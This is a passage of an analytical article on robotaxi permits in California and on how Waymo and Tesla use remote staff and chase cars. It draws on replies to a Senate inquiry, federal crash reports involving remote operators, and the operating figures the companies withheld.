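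The process can take less time than it took Waymo. Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, began testing it with safety drivers in December 2025, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. Awan (2026) reports that Nuro received its driverless testing permit in April, about four months later, and a permit to carry passengers with a safety driver in May. Nuro had tested other driverless vehicles in California before, so a newcomer might need longer. Nuro still can't charge for rides, so the four months covers only the first important step toward a full service.

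It is unclear whether the delay made anybody less safe. Without the rules, a Bay Area rider might have had a driverless Tesla instead of one with an employee at the wheel, and an attentive employee would prevent some crashes. The harm is more likely economic, because drivers' wages keep the fleet smaller and rides more expensive, so fewer people leave their own cars at home. If driverless Teslas are safer than average drivers in the Bay Area, a larger fleet could eventually have prevented some injuries, but nobody has the local data to estimate how many.

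Whether a fleet operates "without serious harm" also depends on more than injuries. In October 2026, the federal regulator was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency estimates the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The petition is not a finding, but as with Waymo and school buses, a fleet could often speed in school zones for months before a child was hurt.

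The records support California's caution through the summer of 2026, and they show that Tesla has had a fair case for driverless testing since October. They do not support the claim that the state has blocked Tesla, unless Tesla applied for a permit after February and has been waiting since. They also do not show whether the cars are ready for San Francisco. Tesla's drivers have supervised the software on Bay Area streets since July 2025, so the company already has the takeover data it would need to estimate how the cars would perform there without drivers. Tesla could replay those takeovers, as Waymo did in Chandler, and publish the results without waiting for a permit.

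## Remote staff and chase cars after the seat is empty

A robotaxi with nobody on board can still get help from people elsewhere. Waymo's remote staff advise the car, while Tesla's can also drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. By the end of August 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Neither company has published how often its cars need help.

Much of the public information comes from a Senate inquiry. On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's staff work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office released the companies' replies in a single file, which opens with a self-driving truck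 maker's reply, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo replied on February 17 and Tesla on March 26.

### A stuck car that gets advice

Suppose a stopped truck blocks a Waymo car's lane and the software isn't sure whether to wait or go around. According to Waymo's letter, remote assistance works like this:

1. **The car sends a request.** It keeps control of the driving and continues to work on the problem.
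2. **Waymo assigns an agent.** The agent must hold a certification for that type of request.
3. **The agent replies.** He or she answers a question about the scene or suggests a path around the truck.
4. **The software checks the suggestion.** It compares the path with what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays or rejects it.

In one of Waymo's videos, a car held off on taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

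### A stuck car that a person drives

Tesla's operators can also give advice, change the car's route or nudge it a short distance forward or backward. If none of this works, an operator can take direct control, which Tesla describes in its letter as a "last resort" for rare cases. The operator can take over only when the car is going 2 miles per hour or less, and the software limits the speed to 10 miles per hour after that. The system checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the car before it accepts commands.

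In May 2026, a Tesla stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. It went onto a grassy slope while getting remote help to leave. The operator kept trying to recover the car and hit a hidden tree stump, according to the copy of Tesla's federal filing in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026). In Waymo's system, the software would have had to find a drivable path out on its own or wait for someone to retrieve the car.

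### What delay and a lost connection do

Delay matters much more when a person is steering remotely. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centers. With the same delay, a remote driver would see the road as it was 0.15 seconds earlier, and a command to brake would take another 0.15 seconds to reach the car. If the driver also needs a second to react, a car moving at 10 miles per hour travels 19 feet before it starts to brake, and a car moving at 45 miles per hour travels 86 feet. Tesla's speed limit therefore prevents much of the danger. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its own delays are.

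Under remote assistance, a delay mostly makes the car wait longer. That can still cause harm if the car is blocking a fire engine, but the car doesn't need an agent's reply to brake for a pedestrian.

If a Waymo car loses its connection, it can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. If the connection fails while someone is driving a car remotely, the software has to take over again or stop the car at once. Tesla's letter describes the checks before an operator takes control, but not what the car does if the connection drops afterwards. At 10 miles per hour, hard braking would stop the car within about 5 feet.

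### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

Waymo has too few remote agents for them to be secretly driving its fleet. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, which would take 200,000 hours at an average of 20 miles per hour. If each agent helps one car at a time, agents could attend to at most about 6 percent of the driving, even if they were always busy. That would average less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides.

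A small staff can fall behind when many cars need help at once, for example when a power outage turns off traffic lights across a city. If one car in ten needed help at the same moment, 70 agents would have 300 requests to handle. At 30 seconds each, the last cars would wait about two minutes. Waymo can move work between centers and call in more agents, but it hasn't published its longest waits.

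Waymo has centers in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half the agents in each country. Only the Event Response Team, which is based in the US, handles the most complex tasks, such as collisions and contact with police. Agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driver's licenses, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where the cars drive.

The overseas staff attracted most of the political criticism. On February 16, the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) asked the US transportation secretary to investigate the use of foreign remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) argues that the longer delay to the Philippines, 250 milliseconds instead of 150, creates a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established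 a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference when an agent takes several seconds to reply, so it is more useful to ask whether the agent understands American traffic rules.

Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a US agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

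### What the audit checked

In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance. By Waymo's account, the auditors spent several days at one of its centers, reviewed training and daily work, and checked whether the agents were assisting the cars rather than driving them. They concluded that Waymo followed the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

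The audit supports Waymo's claim that its agents don't drive the cars. But the industry itself wrote the standard, and Interiano says Aurora "led the charge" to define remote assistance for it. Waymo's summary also omits how often agents gave wrong answers.

Markey's staff cite a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. They take this as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

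The case shows a limit of that safeguard. Software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. A wrong answer about what a sign or signal means is much harder for the software to reject, since it may have requested help after failing to interpret the sign or signal itself. The path past a stopped bus can look clear because there is no obstacle in it.

After a collision, Waymo's cars alert remote staff within about a tenth of a second, but they are designed to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. This is a concern because in October 2023, a Cruise car pulled over after a collision and dragged a woman who was underneath it. Waymo's letter does not explain how its cars make sure that nobody is underneath before they move.

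### Tesla's operators and chase cars

Tesla told Markey that all its remote operators are its own employees and work in Austin or Palo Alto, California, with Palo Alto as a backup for the Austin service. It didn't say how many operators it has, although Markey had asked, so nobody can calculate the kind of limit for Tesla that Waymo's staffing figures provide. The letter also dates from March, when Tesla was running only one unsupervised car at a time.

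According to the letter, operators connect to a car only when Tesla's system assigns them a request, and they don't watch cars continuously.

Dow reported that Tesla also had monitors in a chase car during the first unsupervised rides. If they could stop the robotaxi from there, those early miles were still partly supervised.

A chase car is practical for testing one robotaxi, but it saves no labor because each robotaxi still needs at least one employee. Robotaxi Tracker now counts more than 1,300 cars, and following them all would take about as many people as putting a monitor in each. The early miles with a chase car are a tiny part of Tesla's record.

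Remote driving may become more important as Tesla adds Cybercabs, because an employee who reaches a stuck one can't simply get in and drive it away.

### Five crashes with a remote operator driving

*What Is the Crash Rate of Tesla's Robotaxi?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's analysis of the federal data, lists five crashes in which a remote operator was driving or recovering a Tesla.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Outcome | Monitor on board |
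|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after going over a curb | 8 mph | One minor injury, no hospital visit | Yes |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph | Scraped fender and tire | Yes |
| May 2026, Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph | Property damage | None mentioned |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph | No reported injuries | None mentioned |
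| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph | No reported injuries | None mentioned |

ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* gives the speed of the fence crash. Copies of the federal records confirm the details of the barricade crash (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043*, 2026) and the Houston crash. Details of the two August crashes come from Reyes alone. Motorhead also counts five crashes, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors in January.

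In the two fastest crashes, a monitor was on board and had asked for help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts the monitor behind the wheel, but Austin monitors normally sat in the passenger seat. A monitor could have changed seats and driven the car away, as one did in August 2025, so remote driving was not a last resort in either case.

Tesla recorded the automated system as engaged in all five crashes. It listed the operator as remote in the three later reports, but as "None" for the two Austin crashes with monitors. Electrek (2026) noted that the Houston report was the first in which Tesla formally identified a remote operator. "Engaged" may only mean that the software was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash, but anyone counting crashes from the data fields alone would have attributed the fence and barricade crashes to the software.

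Tesla also didn't answer Markey's question about crashes involving remote staff. It had already reported the fence and barricade crashes to NHTSA, but the public couldn't read the narratives until May.

The three later crashes suggest that remote operators crash more often per mile than Tesla's software does. These crashes make up an eighth of the 24 driverless crashes that Motorhead counts through September. For the two rates to be equal, operators would have had to drive an eighth of the miles, which is very unlikely at 10 miles per hour or less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the operators, who take over in difficult places and judge distances through cameras. Still, they hit a dumpster and a parked car while driving at walking pace or slower.

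### Is a car that needs a remote driver still Level 4?

Motorhead argues that remote driving casts doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4 automation, because a Level 4 system must reach a safe stop without human help. In four of the five narratives, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. Motorhead concedes that this doesn't disqualify Tesla, but points out that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a remote operator driving.

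Tesla answers that its software drives in common and uncommon situations, and that direct control is rare, brief and slow. The Houston crash fits this account reasonably well. If the car stopped safely on a quiet dead-end road, the software met the Level 4 requirement before the operator began to drive. The car was less useful than one that could have turned around by itself, but it didn't depend on a person to avoid a crash.

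The critics have a stronger case when a car stops somewhere dangerous. Tesla wrote that remote driving lets it promptly move a car that "may be in a compromising position". A car that stops on railroad tracks and needs a person to drive it off hasn't reached a safe state. Waymo's 2-mile-per-hour tool is for a similar problem, so Waymo also expects its cars could stop in a dangerous place.

The comparison with Waymo's crash reports is weaker than it looks, because Waymo says it has never used remote driving and so would have no remote-driving crashes however often its cars got stuck. Its alternative is to send an employee to the car, as it often did in San Francisco in 2023. A car that waits 20 minutes in a traffic lane for an employee may be more dangerous than one a remote operator moves within a minute.

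If Tesla's account of its remote driving limits is accurate, remote driving also does little to explain the low count of injury crashes in its unsupervised cars. A safety driver can prevent a crash at 40 miles per hour, but Tesla says its remote operators can't take over until the car has almost stopped.

### The figures that would settle it

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff step in. Waymo and Tesla gave the following information in early 2026:

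| Figure | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help per mile | Withheld, but falling, according to the company | Withheld |
| Share of requests in which a person changes the car's plan | Withheld | Withheld |
| Share of miles that people drive remotely | None | "Rare cases", with no number |
| Average response time | "A matter of seconds" | Withheld |
| Remote staff on duty | About 70 | Withheld |

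Waymo argued that the number of requests for remote help isn't relevant to how well its software drives, because many are extra checks that the car doesn't need. That is a reason to publish the number of requests by type and the share in which an agent's answer changed what the car did, rather than withhold both. Waymo also argued that the data would help competitors. That may be true, but Waymo made the same argument when Markey asked about incidents in which remote staff had contributed to a crash or near miss.

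The federal crash data don't show how often remote staff help, because they include only help that ended in a reportable crash. If Tesla's operators crash in one of every 100 remote drives, three crashes imply about 300 remote drives in the fleet's first 2 million unsupervised miles, or one every 6,700 miles. If they crash in one of every 10,000, there were about 30,000 remote drives, or one every 67 miles. The crash count is compatible with both, but the fleet would depend far more on people in the second case.

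Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 2025 questions may include some of these figures, but Tesla asked NHTSA to keep them confidential. California's 2026 rules require reports of stuck cars. Those reports should provide some data on Waymo, but not on Tesla, which has no driverless cars there. Texas, where most of Tesla's unsupervised driving takes place, doesn't ask for such figures.

Tesla could resolve most of the dispute by publishing the number of remote drives each month and where each car had stopped. One remote drive every 5,000 miles, nearly always from a parking lot or quiet street, would support its description of remote driving as rare help for a safely stopped car. Frequent remote drives out of intersections and traffic lanes would mean that the software often relies on a person to move the car to safety.
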